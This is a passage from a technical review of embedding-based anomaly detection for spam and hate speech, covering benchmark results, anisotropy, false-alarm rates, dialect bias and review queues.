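| ECOD, OpenAI large | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

On SMS spam, DATE scores 0.94 and the best two-step method scores 0.79. On email, the AUROC gap is only about 0.04, but the AUPRC gap is large, so DATE ranks far fewer legitimate emails among the most suspicious.

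DATE works word by word, so it doesn't have to compress the whole message into one vector. Li and colleagues argue that this suits short texts with telltale words, such as "Urgent!" followed by a phone number. Their measurements only partly support this argument. On the dataset with the most telltale words, a set of short texts labelled by emotion, LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings scores 0.93 and DATE scores 0.63. DATE does better on the spam emails, even though they are long and have few telltale words by the same measure.

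The SMS results are harder to compare across benchmarks than the email results because Li and colleagues removed web addresses, special characters and duplicate messages, while Cao and colleagues kept them. LOF with the large OpenAI encoder scored 0.47 on the raw messages with contaminated training and 0.79 on the cleaned messages with clean training. LOF would be expected to improve once the training data no longer contains copies of the spam. But ECOD fell from 0.64 to 0.43, which the change in contamination does not easily explain. The cleaning may have removed some of the odd characters and links that had made the spam extreme.

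### A second look at SMS spam

In the August 2026 version of their benchmark, Xiao and Fan tested the same SMS collection on a larger scale. They trained on 3,000 messages and tested on 2,534, of which 29% were spam. They combined ten general detectors with 33 kinds of embedding to make 330 two-step methods, and averaged the results over five runs.

The best of the 330, which scored 0.95, combined a version of Llama 2 adapted for embeddings with *kernel density estimation*, a detector that places a smooth bump over every training text and adds up the bumps to estimate the density at a new text. The average over all 330 was about 0.75. ECOD had the lowest average of the ten detectors, at 0.60, although it was the best choice for SMS spam in the tests by Cao and colleagues.

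DATE scored only 0.73, compared with 0.94 in the other benchmark. The amount of training data does not explain the gap, because Li and colleagues trained on about 3,160 messages, nearly the same number as in the other benchmark. Their cleaning of the text may have mattered, or the two teams may have trained DATE differently. It is unclear whether an end-to-end method beats the two-step method on text-message spam, because DATE scored well above every two-step method in one benchmark and slightly below the average one in the other.

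kNN again scores below chance, this time with no spam in the training data. It gets 0.35 with GloVe (an older set of word vectors), 0.33 with averaged BERT vectors, and 0.24 with one version of Llama 2. Because kNN searches for neighbours only among the training messages, near-copies of a spam message cannot make it look normal here. Near-copies can therefore explain at most part of kNN's failures on SMS spam.

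The one-class SVM scores 0.83 on the same Llama 2 vectors on which kNN scores 0.24. The spam may lie far from most messages but close to a small, tight group of legitimate ones, such as notices from a phone company. A personal message could then be further from its nearest neighbours than a ringtone advert is from the notices. This would explain both scores, but it is a guess based on them alone.

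Xiao and Fan also prompted two chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, to detect anomalies directly. They showed each model 100 normal texts at a time and asked it to give each new text an anomaly score between 0 and 1. On SMS spam, the chat models got 0.73 and 0.86, while kNN on embeddings from models of the same families got 0.85 and 0.93. On short film reviews, where negative reviews were the anomalies, the chat models scored above 0.80 and the embedding methods stayed close to 0.5. Xiao and Fan conclude that prompting is suited to detecting differences in sentiment, and embeddings to detecting texts that depart from the usual distribution. Both chat models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

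### High scores on news topics

The highest scores in these benchmarks come from separating topics rather than detecting harm. In the tests by Li and colleagues, LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings scored 0.97 at finding entertainment stories among other BBC news. Xiao and Fan report a best score of 0.99 on Reuters news, where stories about earnings and takeovers are normal and everything else is an anomaly, and above 0.99 on some sets of Wikipedia entries. These are good results for finding articles filed under the wrong topic, but they are poor evidence about hate speech, because a hateful post about football has the same topic as a harmless one.

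Xiao and Fan's benchmark includes emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and the best method scores 0.99 on them. The normal emails come from two accounts with more than 10,000 messages each, and the anomalies come from accounts with a single message, so the task is closer to recognising an unfamiliar sender than a harmful email. The dataset is easy to mistake for a spam test because Enron's emails are familiar from research on spam filters.

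Averages over datasets can also mislead about harmful text. kNN averages 0.91 over Xiao and Fan's twelve datasets when the best embedding is used for each, but only one of those datasets, SMS spam, involves harm. In the tests by Li and colleagues, two-step methods do well overall because of their results on news, reviews and emotions, not spam.

Of these three benchmarks, only the one by Cao and colleagues includes hate speech or false news, with 145 hateful or offensive tweets and 115 false claims and news items.

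## Is the weakness in the embedding, its size or the missing labels?

Cao and colleagues struggled to detect hateful tweets with every encoder they tried. A better encoder might help if the embeddings don't capture what makes a tweet hateful, but it would do little if they already capture it and the detector can't identify it as relevant without labels.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to run an ordinary anomaly detector and a *supervised probe* on the same frozen vectors. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the vectors with labels. It might be just a weighted sum of the dimensions, with the weights chosen to separate harmful texts from normal ones. If the probe reliably ranks harmful texts above normal ones and the detector does not, the information is in the vectors, but the detector lacks a way to identify which differences matter.

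The comparison can mislead in both directions. A probe may succeed through a shortcut, such as detecting the topic when most hateful posts in a dataset are about immigration and most harmless ones are about football. It may also fail because it had too few labels or because a weighted sum is too simple. A bad score for both models therefore doesn't prove that the vectors lack the relevant information.

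### One useful dimension among 384

A made-up example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the vectors of normal texts have 384 independent dimensions, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Harmful texts have the same distribution, except that one dimension has a mean of 2.

A probe that has found the right dimension uses only that number as its score. The difference between a random harmful text and a random normal one then has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so

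AUROC = Φ(2 / √2) = 0.92,

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*.

The detector has no reason to prefer any dimension, so it scores each text by its squared distance from the mean, *x*₁² + … + *x*₃₈₄². For normal texts this has mean 384 and standard deviation 27.7. For harmful texts the mean is 388 and the standard deviation is 28.0. The shift adds only 4, which random variation in the other 383 dimensions easily hides:

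AUROC ≈ Φ(4 / √(27.7² + 28.0²)) = Φ(0.10) = 0.54.

Adding more dimensions that have nothing to do with harm makes this worse:

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the squared distance (normal texts) | AUROC of the detector | AUROC of the ideal probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 11.3 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 384 | 27.7 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 3,072 | 78.4 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

To reach 0.92, the detector would need a shift of about 7.7 rather than 2 in 384 dimensions, and about 12.7 in 3,072 dimensions. Measuring distance to the nearest neighbours instead of the mean doesn't avoid the problem, because those distances also sum over every dimension.

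A real probe must find the right dimension from labelled examples, and extra dimensions make that harder too. Suppose its weights are the average harmful vector minus the average normal one. In 384 dimensions, it would reach an AUROC of about 0.67 with 20 labelled texts of each kind, rising to 0.80 with 100 of each and 0.90 with 1,000. In 3,072 dimensions, 100 of each would give only 0.64. A longer vector helps only if the additional numbers carry information about harm.

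### How real embeddings differ

Harm could shift more than one dimension of the embedding. If it shifted 20 of the 384 by 2 each, the squared distance would rise by 80 and the detector's AUROC would be about 0.97. An email with misspelt drug names, a strange link and no sender's name probably differs from office mail in many ways, which would explain why detectors do so well on email spam without labels.

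The dimensions of a real embedding are also correlated and have unequal variances. We can remove the correlation by rotating the axes before the calculation, but the variances will still be unequal, and this matters a great deal.

Suppose that, after the rotation, ten directions have a standard deviation of 5 and the other 374 have a standard deviation of 0.5. The wide directions might reflect topic, and one of the narrow ones might reflect contempt. As before, harmful texts are shifted by two standard deviations. A shift in a wide direction adds 100 to a squared distance whose standard deviation is 112, and the detector's AUROC is about 0.70. A shift in a narrow direction adds 1, and the AUROC is 0.50. An ideal probe would get 0.92 in both cases.

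A detector on real embeddings can therefore do much better than 0.54 when harmful texts differ from the rest along the directions in which the data varies most, and slightly worse when they don't. This would fit the benchmark results, where the same methods find entertainment stories among other news but miss hateful tweets. However, none of those benchmarks measured the directions in which the hateful tweets differ.

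### The same vectors with and without labels

*Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues, 2026) is the closest real counterpart to this comparison. It covers hate speech in three languages and trains two models on the vectors from each of six frozen multilingual encoders. The smallest encoder, potion, has 128 million parameters and 256 dimensions, and gemma has 308 million and 768. The other four, bge, snow, jina and e5, have between 560 and 572 million parameters and 1,024 dimensions.

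The two-class model was CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees and trains on both hateful and harmless comments. It is more flexible than a plain probe but serves the same purpose here. The one-class model was HBOS, the detector that builds a histogram for each dimension. The team used ten-fold cross-validation to test both models only on comments they had not trained on.

| Language | Comments | Hateful or toxic | Best one-class AUROC | Best two-class AUROC | Two-class AUROC with potion |
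|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 12,054 | 54% | 0.69 (jina) | 0.89 (jina) | 0.83 |
| Russian | 163,187 | 19% | 0.89 (e5) | 0.98 (e5) | 0.93 |
| English | 360,493 | 27% | 0.73 (gemma) | 0.86 (e5) | 0.78 |

In this study, labels for both classes helped more than a better encoder. The two-class model outscored the one-class model in all 18 pairings of a language and an encoder, by between 0.09 and 0.30. Potion, the smallest encoder, ignores word order because it only averages a stored vector for each token. With labels for both classes, it still outperformed every one-class model in every language, including those on encoders more than four times its size (last column).

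Vaičiukynas and colleagues trained their one-class model only on comments already labelled as hate speech. It therefore gives a comment a high hate score for resembling known hate speech, whereas the anomaly detector of the earlier sections looks for departures from ordinary text. In the made-up example, training on either group would give the same result because both have the same spread. Real hate speech might be more tightly packed than ordinary text or more scattered, so we can't infer how well a detector fitted to normal comments would have performed. The Russian result of 0.89 may just mean that toxic Russian comments share a lot of vocabulary.

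The models differ in more than their access to labels. HBOS treats every dimension separately, while CatBoost can combine them. Some of the gap must come from this difference, and a better one-class model might close part of it.

The Lithuanian data allow a rough check on whether CatBoost won by learning topics, because they include both neutral and hateful comments on each of five subjects. On gender and sexual orientation, 83% of the comments are hateful, compared with 46% on ethnicity, nationality and race. A classifier that ranked comments only by these five subjects would get an AUROC of about 0.60. CatBoost got 0.89, so the vectors must carry a good deal more than the subject, though narrower topics within each subject could still help. The English result is harder to trust because the data pool many older collections. If some contain more hate speech than others, a classifier can gain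 by recognising which collection a comment came from.

Vaičiukynas and colleagues then reduced every vector to 64 numbers with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which keeps only the uncorrelated directions in which the data vary most. CatBoost's AUROC never changed by more than about 0.01. HBOS got worse in all 18 cases, and its best score in English fell from 0.73 to 0.61.

The 64 numbers left after PCA must still contain nearly all the useful information, or CatBoost would have done worse too, yet the detector lost much of its ability to find hate speech. We would expect the opposite from the table of dimensions, where going from 384 to 64 helps. This may be because a strong pattern in the original vectors affects many correlated dimensions, so HBOS counts it many times. After PCA, HBOS counts it only once, giving it the same weight as the sixty-fourth most important pattern. If hate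 speech follows the strong patterns, that would lower the score.

However, frozen vectors don't contain everything in an easily usable form. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) trained linear probes on four frozen encoders, using datasets of implicit hate speech, which tends to avoid slurs. On ToxiGen, a probe on the encoder NV-Embed came within 2 points of macro-F1 of a version of NV-Embed fine-tuned for the task. But on DynaHate and SBIC, the NV-Embed probe did worse than a fine-tuned version of another encoder, E5. Some of what makes those texts hateful is evidently in the words, but a weighted sum of NV-Embed's dimensions doesn't capture it.

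### Does a larger encoder help?

all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 22.7 million parameters, so it is natural to blame its size when it fails. Its results in the benchmark by Cao and colleagues give little support for that. On email spam, it reached 0.9626 with the one-class SVM, about as good as any encoder with any detector. With iNNE, the detector that isolates texts with spheres, it compares with larger encoders as follows:

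| Encoder | Dimensions | Email spam | Hate speech | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 384 | 0.9526 | 0.4223 | 0.4824 |
| OpenAI small | 1,536 | 0.8673 | 0.4491 | 0.5382 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 2,048 | 0.9122 | 0.4702 | 0.3917 |
| OpenAI large | 3,072 | 0.8230 | 0.4197 | 0.5170 |

MiniLM does poorly on hate speech, but OpenAI's large encoder does equally poorly with eight times as many dimensions. The differences on OLID are too small to interpret with only 21 offensive tweets.

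The results are less clear with kNN as the detector. OpenAI's three encoders score 0.63 or 0.64 on hate speech, while the Llama model scores 0.50 and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scores 0.52, so OpenAI's encoders seem to have some advantage. Size alone is unlikely to explain this, since the Llama and Qwen models are dozens of times larger than MiniLM and still score close to chance. Those two were built to generate text, whereas OpenAI designed its models to produce embeddings.

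Comparisons like these change several things at once, because the encoders differ in training as well as size. Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the length of the vector. They used PCA to cut OpenAI's embeddings from 3,072 dimensions to 768, the same number as BERT has, and ran two detectors on each version:

| Data and detector | OpenAI, 3,072 | OpenAI cut to 768 | BERT, 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
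| AG News, LUNAR | 0.907 | 0.890 | 0.790 |
| AG News, LOF | 0.896 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| Film reviews, LUNAR | 0.664 | 0.681 | 0.467 |
| Film reviews, LOF | 0.652 | 0.624 | 0.498 |

With LUNAR, discarding three quarters of the dimensions barely matters, and OpenAI's vectors remain far better than BERT's at the same length. Li and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that high-dimensional embeddings improve detection, but this experiment suggests that most of the advantage comes from the quality of the encoder. The exception is LOF on news, where OpenAI's vectors lose most of their lead over BERT's. AUPRC also falls there from 0.575 to 0.321, so the ranking gets much worse at the top. Both detectors took longer per text after the reduction. Neither dataset contains harmful text, so the results apply only to topics and sentiment.

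Varying the training while holding the size fixed gives much larger differences, at least for one model. Xiao and Fan tested three versions of Llama 2, all with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions. The first had learned to fill in missing words. The second also had *contrastive training*, which pulls matching texts together as MiniLM's training does, but it used no labelled pairs. The third had contrastive training on labelled pairs. With last-token pooling, their average AUROCs over ten detectors were 0.62, 0.80 and 0.91 on SMS spam, and 0.65, 0.92 and 0.90 on Reuters news.

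Other models follow this pattern less closely. Llama 3 scored about 0.90 on SMS spam whichever training it had, and the contrastive versions of Mistral did slightly worse than the basic one. Still, across all twelve datasets, the versions trained on labelled pairs consistently ranked best. MiniLM also had this kind of training, which may be why it is competitive on spam despite its small size.

The best pooling method varies by dataset, but for the Llama and Mistral models, the last token performed better than both the plain and weighted averages in most cases. The two averages gave nearly identical results overall.

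Xiao and Fan conclude that detection depends largely on the quality of the embedding, and that on vectors from large models, neural detectors have no advantage over simple ones such as kNN. Their tables support this when the anomalies differ in topic. The benefit of a better embedding is harder to see on full-length film reviews, where negative reviews are the anomalies. All 33 embeddings, from the old GloVe word vectors to OpenAI's large encoder, averaged between 0.44 and 0.56. The better encoders scored higher on short film reviews, with averages up to 0.72. Perhaps a long review says so much about plot and actors that its verdict accounts for little of the variation between embedding vectors.

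### Vectors in a narrow cone

Even a good encoder may arrange its vectors in a way that suits detectors poorly. In many language models, the vectors all point in roughly the same direction, filling a narrow cone instead of spreading out evenly, which is called *anisotropy*. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) adds that the cone's main axis carries most of the variance.

A common measure is the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, which would be near 0 if they pointed in all directions equally. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a study of tests for social bias in language models, reports averages of 0.997 for GPT-2, 0.821 for BERT and 0.192 for GloVe. For a large set of vectors of length 1, this average nearly equals the squared length of their mean. The part that all GPT-2 vectors share therefore accounts for 99.7% of their squared length, and the differences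 between texts account for the remaining 0.3%.

The simplest correction is *centring*, which subtracts the mean μ from every vector. This changes cosine similarities a lot, but it cannot change the distance between two texts, because

(*u* − μ) − (*v* − μ) = *u* − *v*.

With Euclidean distance, centring therefore changes kNN or LOF scores only if the vectors are rescaled to length 1 afterwards.

*Whitening* goes further. As *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) explains, it gives every dimension the same variance and removes the correlations between them. One version, for which *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) gives the formula, replaces each vector *x* with

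*y* = *D*Λ^(−1/2)*D*ᵀ(*x* − μ),

where the columns of *D* are the uncorrelated directions and Λ holds the variance along each. Wide directions shrink and narrow ones stretch. A detector can also build this in. Wang adds one based on the *minimum covariance determinant*, which estimates the variances and correlations from the most tightly grouped part of the data so that outliers don't distort them.

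Whitening can reveal a pattern already present in the embeddings. In one GPT-2 bias test, which measures an association with health, it raised the effect size from −0.01 to 1.55. But whitening doesn't always have such a large effect on embeddings that lie in a narrow cone. It changed the significance of five of the ten tests for GPT-2 but only one for RoBERTa, even though RoBERTa's average cosine similarity was also very high, at 0.954.

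Whitening can also do damage, as the example with wide and narrow directions shows. It gives all 384 directions equal variance, as in the original calculation, so the detector's AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.54 if harm lay in a narrow direction but falls from 0.70 to 0.54 if it lay in a wide one. Results on general embedding tasks suggest that the wide directions are often worth keeping. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* compared nine methods and found that full whitening with PCA hurt every model it tested, while removing a single direction gave small but reliable gains for models whose vectors share a large mean. The best way to compare two vectors may also depend on the encoder. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen similarity measures and reported that the choice between cosine similarity and rank-based measures depends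 on how anisotropic the embeddings are.

The work most directly relevant to the two-step method is *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation*, by Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi (2026), presented at the ACL conference in July. They found that encoders trained to judge similarity, as MiniLM was, suit anomaly detection better, partly because the geometry of their vectors fits what detectors assume, and that a simple correction to the vectors after encoding can significantly improve detection. Most of their experiments recast classification tasks from MTEB, a general benchmark for embeddings, as anomaly detection. The correction is worth trying because it requires no harmful examples, but success on these tasks doesn't show that it would help with hate speech.

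Correcting for anisotropy can improve detection only up to a point. The vectors in the 384-dimension example have no anisotropy, because their mean is zero and their dimensions are independent with equal variance. A distance-based detector still scores 0.54 on them, while a probe trained on 100 labelled texts of each kind scores 0.80.

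## How many false alarms would such a detector raise, and on whose text?

Suppose a forum gets 100,000 posts a week, of which 3% are harmful. The moderator picks a threshold at which the detector catches half of the harmful posts and flags 10% of the rest. The detector then flags 1,500 harmful posts and 9,700 harmless ones, so its precision is 13% and the other 87% of its flags are false alarms.

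If only 0.3% of the posts are harmful, the same threshold flags 150 harmful posts and 9,970 harmless ones, and the precision falls to 1.5%. The detector is no worse than before. Write TPR for the share of harmful posts that it flags, FPR for the share of harmless ones, and π for the base rate. Then

harmful flags / harmless flags = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR].

The second factor is 5 in both cases, but the first falls from 0.031 to 0.003. AUROC depends only on TPR and FPR, each of which is calculated within a single class. Deleting nine tenths of the harmful posts at random therefore leaves AUROC roughly unchanged but greatly reduces precision.

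### What the benchmark scores mean in posts

We can turn an AUROC into a rough number of flags by assuming that harmful and harmless scores each follow a bell curve with the same spread. The detector above would then have an AUROC of 0.82. To catch half of the harmful posts, detectors with other scores would need these numbers of false alarms:

| AUROC | Where it comes from | Harmless posts flagged (3% harmful) | Precision at 3% | Precision at 0.3% |
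|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Best result on email spam | 640 | 70% | 18% |
| 0.82 | The example above | 9,700 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 0.64 | Best result on hate speech | 29,700 | 5% | 0.5% |

The first and last scores are the best of the 64 combinations that Cao and colleagues tried with default settings. An email spam detector could be useful at a base rate of 3%. For hate speech, even the best combination would flag almost a third of the forum's text.

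AUPRC reflects precision directly, but Cao and colleagues report only AUROC, including for hate speech and false news. Xiao and Fan report both, on test sets where between 12% and 62% of the texts are anomalies. On their SMS test set, which is 29% spam, the best embedding, from a version of Llama 3, has an average AUPRC of 0.82. OpenAI's large encoder has 0.42, and the GloVe vectors have 0.26, which is below the 0.29 expected by chance. On full-length film reviews, OpenAI's large encoder averages 0.67, only slightly above chance, because 62.5% of the test reviews are anomalies.

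The high share of anomalies in the tests makes precision look better than it would be on a forum. The best average AUROC in the SMS test was about 0.91. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with that AUROC that catches half the spam has a precision of 88% if 29% of the messages are spam, 35% if 3% are, and 5% if 0.3% are.

Some published AUPRC figures are doubtful for another reason. In the formula that McDermott and colleagues give, *F*(*t*) can never exceed 1, and it follows that

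AUPRC ≤ 1 − (1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

For ECOD with OpenAI embeddings on Yelp reviews, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.60 and an AUPRC of 0.86, but with that AUROC, the AUPRC can be at most 0.67. A few of their other figures for reviews and emotions also exceed the limit, while their spam figures stay within it. Tied scores might be the cause, because they can distort the calculation of the area under the curve.

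### Setting a threshold without labels

The moderator could try several thresholds and count the errors if the posts were labelled. Without labels, the usual method is to guess what share of the posts is anomalous and flag that share. PyOD calls this guess *contamination*, and its *API CheatSheet* gives the allowed range as between 0 and 0.5. For most detectors, the setting doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change the AUROC.

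Suppose the moderator guesses 3% and fits the detector with the AUROC of 0.82 to a week's posts. It flags 3,000 of them whatever the true rate is:

| Harmful posts in the data | Posts flagged | Harmful posts among them | Share of harmful posts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3,000 | 80 | 27% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 720 | 24% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,770 | 18% | 59% |

In the middle row, the guess is exactly right, so the detector flags as many posts as there are harmful ones, but three in four flags are still false alarms. The last row probably overstates the detector's performance, because it is calculated as if harmful posts stayed just as unusual after more than tripling in number.

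Other tools don't require the moderator to guess the rate. PyThresh, a Python toolkit that works with PyOD, derives a cut-off from the scores. The isolation forest in scikit-learn, another widely used library, sets its cut-off automatically by default. These options are sensible if the moderator has no idea of the rate, but the cut-off still only separates unusual posts from usual ones.

### When the news changes

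A threshold also goes out of date. Suppose an earthquake happens, and 5,000 of the week's harmless posts are about it. The detector's training data contained nothing like them, so 80% score above the threshold. False alarms rise from 9,700 to 13,200, and precision drops from 13% to 10%. These overall figures don't show that most people who write about the earthquake get flagged, perhaps including people asking whether their relatives are safe.

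The moderator can refit the detector on recent posts. Once the earthquake posts are in the training data, they have plenty of neighbours and their scores fall. But a spam campaign gains neighbours just as quickly. With nightly refits, the four hundred clinic reviews may look normal by the next morning, while with monthly refits the detector may flag people for weeks for discussing the news. The contamination setting also makes each refit flag the same share of posts, so other posts replace those that drop out.

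I would expect drift to matter a good deal on a busy forum, but the benchmarks offer no estimate of how much.

 Li and colleagues list changing streams of text among the things they did not test.

### Whose harmless posts are unusual?

False alarms affect some writers more than others. A post can be unusual because of its topic, or because its writer uses a minority dialect, is still learning the language, or has dyslexia that shows in their spelling. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) raises the general concern that mainstream behaviour tends to reflect the majority's habits, so a detector may flag minorities far more often.

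Most of the evidence on dialect concerns supervised classifiers. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five sets of tweets. All five classifiers tended to classify tweets in African-American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to classify tweets in African-American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less inclined to label it offensive, so part of the bias came from the labels.

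More recent tests suggest that the problem persists:

- Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran an older toxicity classifier, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African-American English and 0.15 for Standard American English. Ghimire treated all the tweets as harmless and did not match them for content, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in what people wrote.
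- Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services flagged too much counter-speech, too many reclaimed slurs and too much content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, yet missed hate expressed in coded terms.
- Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on harmless texts that resemble hate, such as posts that quote a hateful remark in order to oppose it. Qwen3Guard, a recent safety model with 8 billion parameters, flagged between 20% and 31% of them, depending on the language. PolyGuard, another such model, flagged between 57% and 69%. Both were built to judge requests to chatbots, so forum posts are not their intended task.

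An anomaly detector has no labels from which to learn annotators' bias, but it can still flag a group disproportionately because the group is rare. *FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2020) demonstrates this on artificial data with 2,000 points from a majority and 400 from a minority. Outliers were equally common in both groups, and one of the two features differed between the groups but was unrelated to whether a point was an outlier. An autoencoder flagged 2.6% of the majority and 12.8% of the minority, so about half of the flagged points came from the minority, which was a sixth of the data.

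They also ran the autoencoder on 3,982 real tweets, with four in mainstream English for every one in African-American English. In both groups, 5% of the tweets were abusive according to their labels. The results were:

| | Mainstream English | African-American English |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| AUPRC (chance is 0.05) | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The detector could barely find abuse, but it flagged tweets in African-American English almost three times as often as tweets in the other dialect. Labelled abuse cannot explain this difference, because both groups had the same rate of it by design. If annotators overestimated the abuse in African-American English, the true disparity would be worse. A language model assigned the dialects, so some tweets may be in the wrong group.

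This measures dialect bias directly in an anomaly detector, but not in the two-step method, because the autoencoder received 10,000 features per tweet instead of a frozen sentence embedding. The survey *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) found only a few studies of fairness in any kind of anomaly detection. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (Livanos and Davidson, 2024) used photographs of faces and confirmed that under-representation is one source of unfairness and that incidental features, such as the hats that men often wear in photographs, are another. Nobody appears to have published false alarm rates by dialect for a frozen sentence encoder with a separate detector.

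The tweet result may not carry over. An encoder trained mostly on English might place all Welsh posts close together because it cannot distinguish them. With *k* = 5, two Welsh posts would stand out, but twenty might all look normal, including any abusive ones. The encoder might also give little weight to differences in spelling and grammar, which would reduce false alarms on dialect.

The missing test would not need much data. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 texts per language or dialect are enough to detect, with 80% power, one group whose error rate is 20% when the others' is 10%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800. In smaller samples, chance differences can easily look like bias. With ten groups of 100 texts each and a true error rate of 10% in all of them, the best and worst groups will differ by about 9 percentage points on average.

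### When abuse is the normal background

On a forum where a third of the posts contain insults, the detector will tend to pass an insult and flag a polite disagreement. The contamination setting cannot correct this because it moves the threshold without changing how the posts are ranked. PyOD also rejects values above 0.5, so a moderator cannot configure it for a forum where most posts are abusive.

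A detector can do worse than chance even when abuse is fairly rare. The kNN AUROC of 0.17 on SMS spam came from data with about 3% spam. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with that AUROC that flagged the top tenth of our 100,000 posts would catch about 13 of the 3,000 harmful ones, while flagging the same number at random would catch about 300.

In principle, the moderator of the abusive forum could avoid this problem by training the detector on clean text, such as posts from a politer forum. But the detector would then flag the abusive forum's in-jokes, nicknames and favourite subjects along with the insults, because those would also be missing from the training posts.

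### Does a review queue make the errors harmless?

A common reply is that the detector can rank posts for people to review from the top, rather than remove any itself. This is a much better use of a weak detector. If a reviewer needs half a minute per post, reading the 11,200 flagged posts takes 93 hours and finds 1,500 harmful ones. Finding as many by reading posts at random would take about 417 hours.

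The saving is similar at a base rate of 0.3%, but the work is harder to justify. The reviewers spend 84 hours finding 150 harmful posts, or 34 minutes per post, compared with less than 4 minutes before. At both base rates, half of the harmful posts never reach the reviewers.

A forum with one reviewer might only get through the top 1,000 posts. These are the numbers of harmful posts that the reviewer could expect to find, again assuming bell curves:

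| Order of the queue | 3% harmful | 0.3% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 3 |
| AUROC 0.64 | 100 | 10 |
| AUROC 0.82 | 350 | 44 |

Even the weak hate speech detector looks worth having here. However, the assumption matters most at the top of the ranking, where a real forum may have many harmless but unusual posts, like the recipe in Latin. The result on the tweets in *FairOD* is a reason for caution, because an AUPRC of 0.06 when 5% of the tweets are abusive means the queue was hardly better than one in random order.

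A queue can also treat people unequally even when a human makes the decision. At the flag rates from those tweets, if a fifth of 100,000 posts were in African-American English, the queue would hold about 5,000 posts, 41% of them in that dialect. If reviewers wrongly remove the same small share of the harmless posts they read in either dialect, speakers of African-American English still lose harmless posts almost three times as often, because reviewers read a larger share of their posts. If the forum hides flagged posts until somebody has read them, these speakers also wait more often. Cao and colleagues warn that anomaly detection can serve censorship and surveillance, and a queue reduces the risk of censorship more than the risk of surveillance.

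The reviewers' decisions may then become training labels for a classifier. Shekhar and colleagues point out that this can create a feedback loop, because the groups that get the most scrutiny supply the most examples of abuse. Flagging every group's posts at the same rate does not fully solve this. They prove that if a detector does so and is better than chance, then for at least one group, the share of harmful posts among its flagged posts must exceed the share among all its posts. To learn how much abuse each group posts, the forum would also have to review a random sample, and at a base rate of 0.3%, a random 1,000 posts contains about three harmful ones.

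## What can be added to make detection better?

As moderators work through a review queue, they confirm that some posts are harmful. The two-step method doesn't use these confirmed posts, the individual words of a post, the thread around it or the forum's own rules. Researchers have tried adding each of these, and some have changed the vector itself.

### A few labelled anomalies

A few dozen confirmed posts are enough to start training the anomaly score directly. FATE, which Das and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this through *deviation learning*. A network gives each text a raw score *s*, and the method compares that score with reference scores drawn from a standard bell curve. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference scores, the deviation of a text is

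dev(*s*) = (*s* − μ) / σ.

Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SIM*, train with a penalty of this type:

*L* = (1 − *y*) |dev(*s*)| + *y* max(0, *a* − dev(*s*)).

Here *y* is 1 for an anomaly and 0 for any other text, and *a* is a margin. With *a* = 5, an ordinary post at a deviation of 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.3. A harmful post gets a penalty of 3 at a deviation of 2 and no penalty at 6. Training therefore pulls ordinary posts towards zero and pushes the known harmful ones at least five standard deviations above it. The harmful posts don't have to resemble one another, because the penalty depends only on how high each one scores. But in a contaminated archive, training also pulls unlabelled harmful posts towards zero.

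With labels, the network can learn to give more weight to the one useful dimension among 384. How much this helps on real text is less clear. In tests by Liu and colleagues, FATE had an AUROC of 0.95 on SMS spam, compared with 0.74 for the best two-step method. On hate speech, it had 0.68, below the 0.72 of LUNAR with OpenAI's large encoder. These scores may understate FATE's performance, because the tests' protocol trains only on normal texts, which would leave FATE without the labelled examples it needs.

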